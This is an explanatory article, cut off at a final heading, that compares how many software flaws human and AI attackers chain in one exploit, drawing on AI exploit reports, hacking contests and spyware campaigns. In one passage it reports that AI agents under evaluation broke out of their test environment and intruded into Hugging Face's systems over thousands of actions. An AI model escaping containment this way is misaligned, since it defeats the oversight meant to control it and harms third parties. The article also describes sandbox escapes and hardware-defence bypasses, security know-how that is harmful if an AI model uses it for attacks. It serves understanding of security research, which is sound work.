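# How many software flaws can be combined in one attack: human and AI exploit chains compared

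## What an exploit chain is and how its links are counted

An exploit chain is an attack that uses two or more software flaws, each of which makes the next usable or useful. Attackers build chains when no single flaw gives them what they want. A flaw, usually called a "vulnerability" in the technical literature, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the design forbids. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses one or more flaws to do this.

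For most of the history of exploit chains, human specialists built them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in major browsers and operating systems and combined some of them into working exploits, often with no human help after the first instruction. People often say that even skilled human teams manage only a handful of links in one chain, so the report raised the question of whether machines will build longer ones. That question is hard to answer without defining a link, because researchers use the word for several quite different things.

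### Why one flaw is rarely enough

Almost every web page contains JavaScript code, which the browser has to run without giving it access to the user's files or other accounts. The engine that runs this code is large and complicated, and it contains mistakes. Browser makers therefore run page code in a separate process, called the renderer, and put a sandbox around it. A sandbox is a barrier that confines a program, so that an attacker who takes control of the program does not also gain control of the machine.

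Suppose an attacker knows of a memory-corruption flaw in the engine, which lets them read or change memory the program should protect. When a victim opens the attacker's page, the attacker takes over the renderer, which can do little besides draw a web page. To reach the user's files, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the sandbox or in one of the more trusted processes that exchange messages with the renderer. To reach everything on the machine, they may also need a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do.

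Often the attacker also needs to find out where things are in memory, because modern systems place code and data at random locations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, uses the Linux version of this defence to explain why chaining is necessary. An attacker who can write anywhere in the kernel's memory still needs to know where to write. Reading that memory reveals its layout but changes nothing, so the attacker needs both abilities. They first read the memory to learn the layout, then overwrite the record that holds their own privileges.

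The number of barriers also varies. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, has its own sandbox inside the renderer. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this inner sandbox as isolating the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, so that a flaw in the engine does not let an attacker get deeper into the browser. An attacker who gets past it controls roughly one tab and still faces the outer sandbox. According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, a Chrome exploit that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 took this route. One flaw in V8 let a malicious page corrupt memory, and additional weaknesses helped the attack leave the affected memory area, defeat other protections and escape the browser's sandbox. The page could then start the Calculator app on a Mac, a common and harmless way to show that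 it could also have started a harmful program.

Attackers can chain flaws on phones too. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes how the company's security researchers combined flaws they had reported in Google and Qualcomm components to get from the Chrome browser into the kernel of an Android device. In PentesterLab (2026), Louis Nyffenegger, who runs a security training company, lists the general parts of a chain: memory corruption for initial control, a sandbox escape, a privilege escalation to reach the kernel, and a persistence mechanism to survive a reboot. These four steps don't always take exactly four flaws, because one flaw can sometimes accomplish two steps and one step can require two flaws.

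The number of flaws an attack needs depends on the attacker's goal as much as on the defences. Somebody who wants the victim's cookies and browsing history can stay inside the browser, and Kumari describes a Safari chain that did so by breaking the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. A count therefore means little without a stated start and goal. A full chain runs from the attacker's starting point to the final goal with the normal defences switched on, and plenty of impressive work stops short of that. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits against Firefox's JavaScript engine, but the target, according to a footnote, was a test program that imitated the browser's page process without its sandbox. Each of those exploits would be one part of a longer chain against the real browser.

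### Flaws, primitives, gadgets and steps

Chain depth, the number of distinct flaws a working chain needs, is the most useful count for comparing attackers. Published accounts do not always give it, and it is easy to use one of three other numbers instead.

One way to count the links in a chain is by primitives, which are abilities gained from a flaw, such as reading or writing memory, that later steps build on. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the researcher Sean Heelan describes giving two AI agents a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. No public exploit for the flaw existed, so the agents worked by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error. Both turned the flaw into what Heelan calls an "API" for reading and changing the target program's memory. Because this one flaw gave at least two primitives, counting primitives gives at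 least twice the total that counting flaws does.

Counting gadgets as links inflates the number much more. A gadget is a short piece of a program's own code that an exploit reuses. Modern systems generally block attackers from running code they have placed in memory as data, so attackers string gadgets together instead. This technique is called return-oriented programming (ROP), and practitioners call the resulting sequence a "ROP chain", but its links are pieces of code rather than separate flaws.

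An exploit in the April 2026 report shows how much the counts can differ. Mythos Preview attacked FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, through the part of its kernel that serves files to other machines over a network. The model found a 17-year-old flaw that makes the kernel copy data from an incoming request into a space too small to hold it. The flaw lets someone without a password overwrite the kernel's record of which code to run next. The model used this to build a sequence of 20 gadgets that gives the attacker administrator access. The sequence was too long for the overflow, so the model split it across six requests, five to put data in place and a sixth to trigger the attack.

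This exploit uses 20 gadgets and six attack requests, but only one flaw. The public register of disclosed flaws, which assigns each a CVE identifier, lists it as CVE-2026-4747. Because it uses a single flaw, the exploit is not an exploit chain as defined here, although a reader could easily take the phrase "20-gadget ROP chain", near the top of Anthropic's report, to mean 20 vulnerabilities.

One flaw sufficed because the target lacked two defences. FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel sits in memory, so the attacker needs no separate leak to locate the gadgets. For this function, the compiler had also omitted the check that normally detects such an overflow. On a kernel with both defences, an attacker would probably have needed at least one more flaw. The minimum chain length for a target is the fewest known flaws that suffice to reach a given goal on it. It describes the target and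 what people currently know about it, whereas chain depth describes an exploit that somebody has built. As Nyffenegger points out, a chain fails if any link fails, so a sensible attacker wants as few links as possible.

Even the count of one depends on what qualifies as a flaw. To reach the faulty code, an attacker must first know certain details about the server, which another part of the same server provides to anyone who requests them. Carlini and colleagues treat this as ordinary behaviour and count no second flaw. A stricter auditor might call it an information leak and count two flaws. One seems the better count, since the server is responding as its designers intended.

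Counting every step in an intrusion, including each command, probe and failed attempt, gives the largest numbers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, an opinion column, puts the campaign at more than 17,000 actions, a count that reflects the agents' persistence, since most of the actions did not advance the attack. The successful path used a few ordinary weaknesses. The column names a zero-day in a package proxy, a file-reading flaw and a template injection in a data pipeline, followed by the use of stolen credentials. It also lists configuration problems such as overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The chain's depth is perhaps three to six, depending on how many of those problems one counts separately.

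### When is it one flaw and when is it two?

Counting flaws is the best of the four methods, but the count can be ambiguous. In OpenBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a way to crash machines remotely, which Carlini and colleagues explain as two bugs. The first is a missing check on a number in an incoming message, typically harmless by itself. The second is a faulty operation that can be triggered only through the first. That fits the definition of a chain rather well. Yet Carlini and colleagues also present the finding as a single 27-year-old bug, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found one entry for it in OpenBSD's list of corrections.

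Design decisions also make links hard to count. The SC Media column describes an attack on a desktop AI tool, Claude Cowork, that combined a flaw in the Linux kernel with the read and write access that the tool's virtual machine had to the host computer's entire file system, which the column calls an implementation detail. The kernel flaw has a CVE number, but whether the file-system access is also a flaw depends on what one thinks the virtual machine was for. If it was meant to protect the host, the access counts as a second flaw and the chain has a depth of two.

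Some links are logic flaws, which are flaws in what a program permits and can be used without corrupting memory. Carlini and colleagues mention one in which the Linux kernel deliberately reveals a memory address to ordinary programs, undoing the randomisation described above. A chain can use a logic flaw to find addresses and a memory-corruption flaw for the rest, and each flaw counts as one link.

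The difficulty of building a chain also depends on whether its flaws were already known. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it. An n-day is a flaw the maker has already disclosed or fixed, and attackers can still use it on systems without the fix. A chain of n-days can be as deep as a chain of zero-days, but its builder may have started with a description of each flaw and a fix that points to the faulty code.

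Finally, finding more flaws does not necessarily make chains longer. Kumari reports that Google assigned 62 CVE identifiers to Anthropic's Chrome findings, including 13 sandbox escapes and 21 flaws that could help compromise the renderer. In theory, that allows 273 pairings of a renderer flaw with an escape, each with a depth of two. Many would not work in practice, and some would also need a memory leak. More discoveries mostly give an attacker alternatives for the same link, and they might even shorten chains if one new flaw replaces two old ones.

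### The claim about human teams

The belief that skilled humans can chain at most a handful of flaws does not seem to come from a published study or from a named expert who gave a number.

The closest published explanation of why chaining flaws is harder for people than for AI is TechRadar's *AI is having its "Ford T" moment*, a column by a vice-president at the technology firm Presidio who has written exploits by hand. The column says that humans get tired, lose track of the state of the system they are attacking and miss edge cases. It calls it "exceptionally difficult" for a person to chain a memory leak to a buffer overflow to a privilege escalation, because the environment changes after each step, and argues that Mythos does this without difficulty. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on professional experience and includes no figures on the chains human teams have built. The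 column's example of a chain that is very hard for a human has only three links.

The SC Media column argues that no human attacker could keep up thousands of mostly fruitless actions for days, which sounds right. It also reports, from Hugging Face's own disclosure, that a capable human could have found the same flaws. The limit it describes is therefore on steps and patience, and is compatible with human chains of any depth. Nyffenegger's list of four links describes what modern exploits usually need and doesn't set a maximum.

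My best guess wouldn't be safe to rely on here, so it's better to treat the claim as folklore with a plausible explanation.

### The claim about machines

The corresponding claim for AI comes from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. He makes it in a video the company released on 7 April 2026 to announce Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. In Willison's transcription, Carlini says the model can "create exploits out of three, four, or sometimes five vulnerabilities" that in sequence produce a sophisticated result. He first describes the case of two flaws, neither of which gets an attacker very far alone. Because he refers to vulnerabilities, his claim is about chain depth and not about gadgets or steps.

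Anthropic's written report of the same day gives slightly lower counts. It describes nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combine two, three and sometimes four flaws, and a browser exploit that combines four. It identifies no exploit that combines five. One attack that may have combined five led from a web page into the operating system's kernel, but the report doesn't give its total, and Anthropic's staff helped the model to extend it.

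Carlini's sentence contains no comparison with people. The written report compares the model with people only on speed. Expert penetration testers said that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Taken at face value, the claim of five flaws for the machine is also within the limit of a handful that folklore sets for humans.

More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched in April, so the company withheld most details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the documents instead. A fingerprint lets Anthropic show later that it held a given file at the time, but it proves nothing about what the file contains, as the report concedes. The security technologist Bruce Schneier adds in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that outsiders cannot tell whether the showcased examples are representative without knowing the rate of false alarms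 in the model's unfiltered output. That objection applies to Carlini's "sometimes", because outsiders cannot tell how often the model chains four or five flaws. It is weaker against the claim that such chains are possible at all, because a single working exploit with five necessary flaws would be enough to show that.

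## The longest published human chains: Chrome in 2012 and a Samsung phone in 2017

Two contest results show that people can chain more than a handful of flaws. In 2012 Sergey Glazunov broke out of Google's Chrome browser using a chain that Google's engineers eventually counted as 14 links. In 2017 researchers at the security firm MWR Labs used 11 flaws to plant an app on a Samsung phone. Both counts come from people who knew the whole chain. A strict count would be lower for both, but probably still more than five.

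Hacking contests provide good evidence because contestants must demonstrate a working exploit to the organisers and then tell them which flaws it used.

### Six flaws in Chrome

In March 2012, Google held Pwnium, a contest for attacks on Chrome. According to IT Business, the top prize of $60,000 was for exploits that used only flaws in Chrome's own code and persisted on the machine afterwards. Two people won it, Glazunov and a contestant known as Pinkie Pie.

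The Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012), written by the project behind Chrome, counts six flaws in Pinkie Pie's chain. The first let an ordinary web page start a type of plug-in that Chrome normally reserved for installed extensions and apps. The plug-in ran in an even tighter sandbox than the page did, but it could send commands to the graphics process. The second flaw, an arithmetic mistake in that process, let Pinkie Pie write eight bytes past the end of a buffer. He used this to read and write any address in the graphics process and then, with a ROP chain, to run code there.

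The graphics process had a somewhat looser sandbox. The third flaw let it connect to the message channel of a newly started page process before that process did, and so impersonate it. The fourth flaw let an ordinary page process open one of Chrome's privileged internal pages. Pinkie Pie used it to open the extension manager, and then took over the manager's channel. The last two flaws let the extension manager specify where to load an extension from and install a certain kind of plug-in without asking the user. That plug-in ran outside the sandbox with all the user's rights.

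The second of these is a memory-corruption flaw, and the other five are logic flaws. Each of the six flaws gave Pinkie Pie something the next one required, so six is a fair count of the chain's depth.

### Why the count for Glazunov's chain kept growing

Glazunov's chain is harder to count. At the end of the contest, Infosecurity Magazine's *Teen hacks Chrome near end of Google's Pwnium* reported two flaws for each winner. In May, the Chromium Blog put Glazunov's total at roughly ten. In June, the blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) raised it to 14 "bugs, quirks and missed hardening opportunities", with a footnote marking the number as approximate.

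The chain used no memory corruption. It started with a flaw that let the attacker's script run inside other sites' pages. Google's engineers found that this was actually two flaws, one that corrupted the browser's internal state and one that fired events at the wrong moment. Together, they might also have allowed a memory-corruption attack, and the engineers suggest that Glazunov may have avoided one because of Chrome's defences.

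Running script in other sites' pages was a serious attack, but the prize required a lasting attack on the user's account. Most of the remaining links moved the script into Chrome's own internal pages, which can do things that websites can't. One flaw put the script in an internal error page, which lacked the policy that would have blocked the script. Three more flaws got it into a process that Chrome treated as partly privileged, and another two let it steer a privileged window to the downloads page without the window losing its privileges. From there Glazunov could save a harmful library to the disk and start an ordinary Windows program, which loaded the library because of a quirk of Windows' design.

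The write-up cites seven entries in Chrome's bug tracker, one of which covers the two flaws at the start of the chain, making eight flaws. The other items in Google's total seem to be missing protections and odd but intended behaviour, such as the Windows quirk. Google paid the full prize, so it evidently didn't regard that quirk as a flaw outside Chrome. The engineers also say they left out some details, so eight is probably a minimum. Any reasonable count falls between eight and 14, and one person is credited with the whole chain. Google didn't publish how long either winner had prepared.

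Glazunov and Pinkie Pie both relied on a flaw that let an unprivileged page open a privileged one, and both write-ups include the same tracker entry for it. This suggests that some flaws are easier to find than others, even when the chains are very different.

### Eleven flaws in a Galaxy S8

By a strict count, the longer of the two chains comes from Pwn2Own, a series of contests run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. At the mobile contest in November 2017, MWR Labs attacked a Samsung Galaxy S8 through Samsung's web browser. Childs (2017), in *The Results*, ZDI's account of the day, counts 11 flaws "plus some 'features'" and calls it the longest exploit chain in Pwn2Own history.

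Georgi Geshev and Rob Miller, who presented the work in *Chainspotting* (2018), also count 11 flaws and say they were spread over six applications. They don't say how long the work took. ZDI credits the entry to MWR Labs as a team, so people other than Geshev and Miller may have helped.

Geshev and Miller wanted to install an app of their choice on the phone when its owner opened a web page. According to their slides, they started with a flaw in the middle of the chain. When Samsung Notes unpacked a memo, it could be made to write a file outside the intended folder. They then had to find a way to get a memo from a web page into Notes, and a use for the file that Notes would write.

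The first half of the chain took several steps. Samsung's browser would download a memo file automatically, and a link could then send the victim to Chrome. There, the attackers' script could find the internal number the phone had given the memo by trying one number after another. A flaw in Google's app store then let the script pass the memo to Notes.

For the second half, the attackers used Samsung's app store, Galaxy Apps, in which Samsung's developers had left old testing code. This code read its settings from the phone's shared storage, where Notes could write, so the attackers could point the store at their own server. The new settings took effect only when the store restarted, so the attackers crashed a telephone component to make the phone reboot. To reach that component, they needed a flaw in another Samsung app and had to get a second automatic action past Chrome, which normally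 blocked it. After the reboot, Galaxy Apps checked for updates through the attackers' server and installed their app.

The app was marked as written for an old version of Android, so the phone granted it permissions without asking the owner. Google documents this kind of backward compatibility, so it is presumably one of the "features" in ZDI's count. Finally, a contacts component that Samsung had modified started the new app.

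Geshev and Miller describe what each link did but don't number the links, and the total is slightly uncertain. The Pwnie Awards, an annual and partly humorous prize for security research, credit them with 12 logic flaws in *The 2018 Pwnie Winner For Best Client-Side Bug*.

### Were all eleven necessary?

Some of the flaws were needed only because of the contest. Contestants had three attempts of five minutes each, but Android would not run a repeating task, such as the store's check for updates, more often than every 15 minutes. Geshev and Miller got round this limit by exploiting an arithmetic error in Android's scheduler, which they say had no security implications in itself. An attacker outside the contest would not have needed the error, because they could have waited for the task to run.

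A patient attacker could probably have left out more than that. Phones restart now and then anyway, so someone willing to wait could have skipped the crash, the flaw used to reach the crashing component and perhaps the trick in Chrome, leaving a depth of seven or eight. It seems right to keep the link that started the installed app in the count, because a real attacker would usually want the app to run. That link still looks like another product of the rules, since Geshev and Miller had assumed that installation would be enough until ZDI told them the app also had to run and extract data.

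A better test of whether all the flaws were necessary is whether someone else reached the same goal with fewer. The Chinese team 360 Security had done so the day before, Childs reports, using two flaws to attack the same phone through the same browser. Their exploit also survived a reboot.

Dai and Gong describe the two flaws the team used in *Attacks and analysis of the Samsung S8 from Mobile PWN2OWN*. The first, in the browser's JavaScript engine, gave the team control of the page process. The second, in how a central Android system process handled graphics memory, let them escape the sandbox and install apps. Both are memory-corruption flaws. The first was an n-day flaw. Another researcher had already reported it, but Samsung's browser still contained an old copy of the engine. Two flaws were therefore enough for this goal on this phone when MWR Labs used 11.

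Chrome offers a similar but less exact comparison. In October 2012, seven months after his six-flaw chain, Pinkie Pie won the same top prize again at Google's second contest. The Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012) describes only two flaws this time, one to take over the page process and one to escape the sandbox. This doesn't prove that two flaws would have been enough in March, because the browser had changed since then. But Google had fixed the earlier flaws and added further defences, which should have made the task harder.

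So the chains really had the depth their builders claimed, give or take a few links, and the targets didn't demand it.

### Why long chains consist of logic flaws

A memory-corruption exploit usually depends on where the target program has placed things in memory, and a wrong guess tends to crash the program. Pinkie Pie could rely on Windows putting the relevant buffers in fairly predictable places, but attackers can't always do so. Each exploit of this kind also adds another chance for the chain to fail. A logic flaw is a mistake in the program's own rules, and it normally produces the same result each time, so an attacker can add a seventh or eighth logic flaw without making the chain much less reliable.

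This explanation is convincing, but none of the contest accounts includes a success rate to support it. It also has exceptions. The trick that got a second action past Chrome on the Samsung phone had to fit within about 100 milliseconds. Pinkie Pie's impersonation of a page process was also a race, because he had to connect to the channel first.

Each logic flaw tends to give the attacker rather little. A single memory-corruption flaw let 360 Security read and write any part of the browser process's memory and run their own code in it. MWR Labs needed several flaws just to deliver a file to a note-taking app. The Pwnie Awards joke that Geshev and Miller could have managed with fewer than four memory-corruption flaws. Geshev and Miller, who had praised logic flaws at an earlier conference, themselves ask whether such flaws are still an advantage when they force the attacker to build such a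 long chain.

Finding these flaws also takes a different kind of work. Geshev and Miller had to search the phone's many apps for useful behaviour, and a plain text search for one commonly misused function returned 4,610 matches. They built a tool to check automatically which of the suspicious functions an outside app could reach.

The best published description of such a search is *Chainspotting 2* (Gannon, 2025), which covers an attack on a Samsung Galaxy S24 at a later contest, Pwn2Own Ireland 2024. The attack used five logic flaws, each with its own CVE identifier. The first three took Gannon from a web link to being able to open any screen that an app on the phone made available to other apps. The fourth let him install an app without a check on who had signed it, provided the file was already somewhere the installer could read. Two weeks before the contest, Gannon had these four flaws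 but no way to put the file there.

By then Gannon had found another flaw, in Google's TV app, which exposed files to other apps, but he couldn't use it because the TV app couldn't read the folder where his download ended up. He eventually completed the chain when he found that Samsung's file-sharing service would let a nearby phone choose where to save a file. This made the attack less practical, since the attacker now needed a second phone close to the victim's. Gannon was missing one particular link, and the number of app screens he had to consider had grown from 413 to 2,219 after his third flaw. He doesn't seem to have had any trouble keeping track of five links.

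### Ordinary winning entries

Most entries are much shorter. On the first day of Pwn2Own Ireland 2025, all 17 attempts succeeded, using 34 unique flaws, an average of two per attempt (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*). The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) reports that a pair of researchers called Team DDOS used eight flaws, while entries against a printer and a home storage device used one each. If all eight of Team DDOS's flaws are in the total, the other 16 entries averaged about 1.6.

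The highest count among these recent entries is eight, but that attack covered two devices, a router and a storage device made by QNAP. It was an entry in ZDI's "SOHO Smashup" category, where contestants break into a router and use it to attack a second device on the same network. The count therefore isn't directly comparable with eight flaws in one browser.

Entries against large commercial products in 2026 were in the same range. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that Cheng-Da Tsai, known as Orange Tsai, escaped the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser with four logic flaws and took over a Microsoft Exchange mail server with three. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) describes a colleague's attack on Microsoft SharePoint that needed two flaws.

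| Contestant and year | Target | Flaws | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov, March 2012 | Chrome | 8 to 14 | $60,000 |
| Pinkie Pie, March 2012 | Chrome | 6 | $60,000 |
| Pinkie Pie, October 2012 | Chrome | 2 | $60,000 |
| 360 Security, 2017 | Galaxy S8 | 2 | $70,000 |
| MWR Labs, 2017 | Galaxy S8 | 11 | $25,000 |
| MWR Labs, 2017 | Huawei Mate 9 Pro | 5 | $25,000 |
| Team DDOS, 2025 | QNAP router and storage device | 8 | $100,000 |
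| Synacktiv, 2025 | Synology storage device | 1 | $40,000 |
| Orange Tsai, 2026 | Microsoft Edge | 4 | $175,000 |
| Orange Tsai, 2026 | Microsoft Exchange | 3 | $200,000 |

### What the prizes reward

Nothing in the table suggests that contests pay by the flaw. MWR Labs earned about $2,300 for each flaw in its Samsung chain, and 360 Security earned $35,000 for each of its two. The prize depends on the target and on what the attack achieves. At the 2017 contest, later finishers in a category also received less. ZDI gave both Samsung entries 11 points towards the overall title.

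An extra link can cost the contestant money, however. When two contestants submit the same flaw, ZDI calls it a collision and reduces the later one's prize. In 2017 another 360 Security entry used three flaws to attack an iPhone over Wi-Fi. A competitor had already used one of them, so ZDI counted the entry as a partial success and paid $20,000. In 2025, according to Childs, a contestant called Xilokar used four flaws against a Philips Hue lighting controller, and one was a collision. The manufacturer might also fix any of the flaws just before the contest. Apple, Google and Huawei all released updates the night before the 2017 event, and ZDI installed them on the phones before breakfast.

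Other rules make chains longer. The rules for Pwnium's top prize barred Glazunov and Pinkie Pie from using a flaw in the Windows kernel, which might have taken them past several of Chrome's barriers at once. A five-minute limit or a requirement that the attack survive a reboot can also add a link. The number of flaws in a contest chain therefore depends partly on the rules, and an attacker with different constraints might need more or fewer for the same target.

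### Rare because they are hard, or because nobody needs them?

The second is probably closer to the truth, at least for the products in these contests. Contestants have good reasons to keep a chain short. In the closest comparison available, a two-flaw chain compromised the same phone a day before an 11-flaw chain did. A team with two strong memory-corruption flaws has no reason to look for nine more. MWR Labs seems to have built long chains because it chose to work with logic flaws, and its attack on a Huawei phone at the same contest used five flaws.

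Long chains still aren't easy. Gannon's was the only phone entry at the 2024 contest, compared with 61 entries for other kinds of device, and he nearly failed to complete it. Contest results also leave out people who gave up halfway through a chain and never registered, so we can't tell from them how often a long chain is possible but too much work. But human chains in these contests reached at least eight flaws in 2012 and 11 in 2017, well above the maximum of five that Carlini claimed for Mythos Preview.

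The folklore about human limits might still hold for memory-corruption flaws alone. Glazunov's chain and the Samsung chain contain none, and Pinkie Pie's six flaws include only one, so these three chains don't contradict the claim that people can combine only a handful of memory-corruption flaws in one exploit.

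## Operation Triangulation and other chains used in real attacks

Makers of phone spyware rely heavily on memory-corruption flaws and can afford to buy them, so their attacks are a good place to look for long chains of such flaws. The best-documented iPhone chains use four or five flaws on any one phone, which fits the common belief that chains have a handful of links. But spyware makers, like contestants, have good reason to keep their chains short, so these counts are weak evidence of how many flaws a team could combine if it had to.

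### Four zero-days on Kaspersky's own phones

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its office Wi-Fi and found that someone had put spyware on its employees' phones. The company called the campaign Operation Triangulation and investigated it for more than six months. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) published the whole chain that December and called it the most sophisticated they had seen. The chain used four zero-days and worked on versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, up to 16.2.

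The attack began with an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing its owner anything. The first flaw was in how the phone handled an undocumented font instruction from the early 1990s. It let the attackers run their own code, but without the kernel's access to the rest of the phone. The second flaw, an arithmetic error in how the kernel maps memory, let them read and change all of the phone's physical memory.

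That would have been enough on many computers, but recent iPhones have a hardware-backed defence called the Page Protection Layer, which guards the most sensitive parts of kernel memory even from someone who can write to the rest. The third flaw let the attackers bypass this defence and write to the protected memory directly, through hardware registers that Apple's own software never uses.

According to Larin and colleagues, the attackers could now do anything they liked with the phone, including running spyware. But they first erased the traces of the attack, opened Safari invisibly and loaded a web page that checked whether the phone belonged to the intended victim. If it did, the page attacked Safari through the fourth flaw. The attackers then exploited the two kernel flaws again, with largely different code, and installed the spyware.

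The chain therefore has four distinct flaws but uses flaws six times. The Stack, a technology news site, calls it a 14-step chain, counting stages rather than flaws. The chain as built has a depth of four because the spyware arrived through Safari, but three flaws would probably have been enough for the same goal. Larin and colleagues don't explain why the attackers went through Safari. Perhaps they already had a way of installing spyware through it and found it easier to reuse than to rewrite.

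The chain arguably used five flaws. Recent iPhones use pointer authentication (PAC), which attaches a cryptographic signature to some of the addresses a program stores in memory, making it harder to redirect the program by overwriting them. Larin and colleagues mention that the attackers could bypass PAC, but don't include the bypass among the four zero-days. Earlier in 2023, Kaspersky had counted five vulnerabilities, four of them zero-days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Triangulation iOS Attack Details Revealed*, that earlier count included two flaws for getting past hardware defences, while the December account names one. The extra flaw may be the PAC bypass.

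The four links also differed enormously in difficulty, which a count of links doesn't show. In iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*, Larin calls the memory-mapping flaw "easy" to exploit and the hardware flaw "insane". He and his colleagues searched Apple's firmware and published source code for the registers and found nothing. They had thought that a secret hash protected the feature, until the hardware hacker Hector Martin showed that the supposed hash was an error-correcting code. His finding makes it a little more plausible that the attackers found the feature by experiment, but they would still have needed to know that it existed, where each register was and in what order to use them. Nobody outside the operation knows whether they worked this out or saw information revealed by mistake.

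### Coruna: 23 exploits in five chains

In March 2026, Google described two exploit kits used in later attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) covers the first, which contained 23 exploits and five full chains. It targeted iPhones running versions of iOS released between 2019 (iOS 13) and December 2023.

Dividing 23 by five gives an average of 4.6 exploits per chain, but this isn't the depth of any particular chain. The kit identifies the phone's model and iOS version, then selects exploits that work on it, so most of the 23 are alternatives. The table below sorts them by function. Its last three columns estimate how many exploits the kit would need on one phone, based on the version ranges Google lists.

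| Job | In the kit | iOS 13 | iOS 16.5 | iOS 17.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write the browser's memory | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Get past pointer authentication | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Escape the page's sandbox | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack the kernel | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Get past the Page Protection Layer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

These totals are approximate because Google was still analysing the kit and because, for some versions, two exploits could do the same job and the table counts only one of them. Some phones seem to need no separate sandbox escape, presumably because the attackers could reach the kernel flaw from the process running the web page.

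The average number of exploits per chain is close to the real depths only because the kit has five chains and five or six alternatives for most jobs. A kit with ten browser exploits and a single kernel exploit that works with all of them would contain 11 exploits and ten chains, for an average of 1.1 exploits per chain, although each chain would have a depth of two.

The figure of 23 is also a count of exploits, which may not each rely on a separate flaw. Eleven of them have no CVE identifier, including all five for pointer authentication, so outsiders can't easily check.

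Researchers at Kaspersky also collected the kit, from distribution links that still worked when Google published its findings. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's kernel exploits is an updated version of the one from Operation Triangulation. The kit also keeps its access to kernel memory for later use, whereas the Triangulation attackers exploited the same kernel flaws twice. This better engineering removed several stages from the attack without changing the number of flaws.

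### DarkSword: six flaws, five per phone

The second kit, DarkSword, attacked iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists six flaws, three of which were zero-days when attackers used them. DarkSword used only five against any one phone, because two of the six, both in Safari's JavaScript engine, serve the same purpose. Apple fixed the first of these in iOS 18.6, and DarkSword used the other from that version onwards.

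The next flaw lets the attackers bypass pointer authentication and run code in the page's process. Safari's sandbox has more than one layer, so they need two more flaws to escape it. One takes them into the process that draws graphics, and the other into a media service with wider access to the system. The last flaw gives them control of the kernel. Google classes three of the five as memory corruption and a fourth as a memory-management flaw, so the chain is a reasonable example of the kind the contest winners mostly avoided.

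DarkSword has no exploit to bypass the Page Protection Layer, which the Triangulation attackers needed their "insane" hardware flaw to get past. This layer and its successor help prevent a phone from running machine code that Apple hasn't approved. DarkSword's developers didn't need to run such code because they wrote every stage, including the spyware, in JavaScript. This took more programming, but they didn't have to find at least one more flaw.

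Google counts the pointer-authentication bypass as one of DarkSword's flaws, but Larin and colleagues did not include Triangulation's bypass among its four. By Google's method, Triangulation would probably also have a depth of five, so I don't think a difference of one between these chains means much.

### How defences change the number of flaws

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's latest yearly review of zero-days, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and found several chains of three or more flaws. They argue that better defences have led some attackers to combine more flaws to reach the best-protected parts of a device, and others to settle for less access, which takes fewer flaws.

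Two attacks on Android phones went in the first direction. In each, one flaw gave the attackers control of Chrome's page process, a second gave them control of its graphics process, and a third gave them control of the kernel. The second flaw was in software for a particular make of graphics chip, so it worked only on some phones. Charrier and colleagues note that every browser sandbox escape they found in 2025 depended on the operating system or the hardware. An attacker who wants to cover many kinds of phone therefore needs more flaws, although each chain can stay the same length.

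A set of malicious image files for Samsung phones relied on a single memory-corruption flaw. A Samsung service that scans the pictures on the phone processed this image format without a sandbox, so the flaw let the attackers take over the service and reach all the owner's photos and videos. They didn't control the whole phone, but an attacker who mainly wants the photos doesn't need to. Google hasn't confirmed that anyone used this flaw as a zero-day.

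Short chains can still achieve a lot on a well-defended phone. Google's research team Project Zero (2026) built a two-flaw chain against the company's Pixel phone that needed no click from the owner. One researcher found the first flaw in less than two days, and another found the second in less than one. This was research, not an attack, and those times don't include the further work of exploiting the flaws.

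Outside phones, chains often mix new flaws with old ones. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on a SonicWall appliance, which companies use to give employees remote access. The first flaw got the attackers past the login, the second let them run commands, and the third, a zero-day, gave them full control. SonicWall had already fixed the first two, one of them without assigning a CVE identifier, so the three flaws have only two identifiers. An attacker who had stolen a valid login session could have skipped the first flaw.

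According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's previous review found that about 90% of the chains with several zero-days targeted mobile devices. The SonicWall chain wouldn't appear in such a count, because only one of its flaws was a zero-day. The count may therefore understate how common long chains against office equipment are.

### The cost of each link

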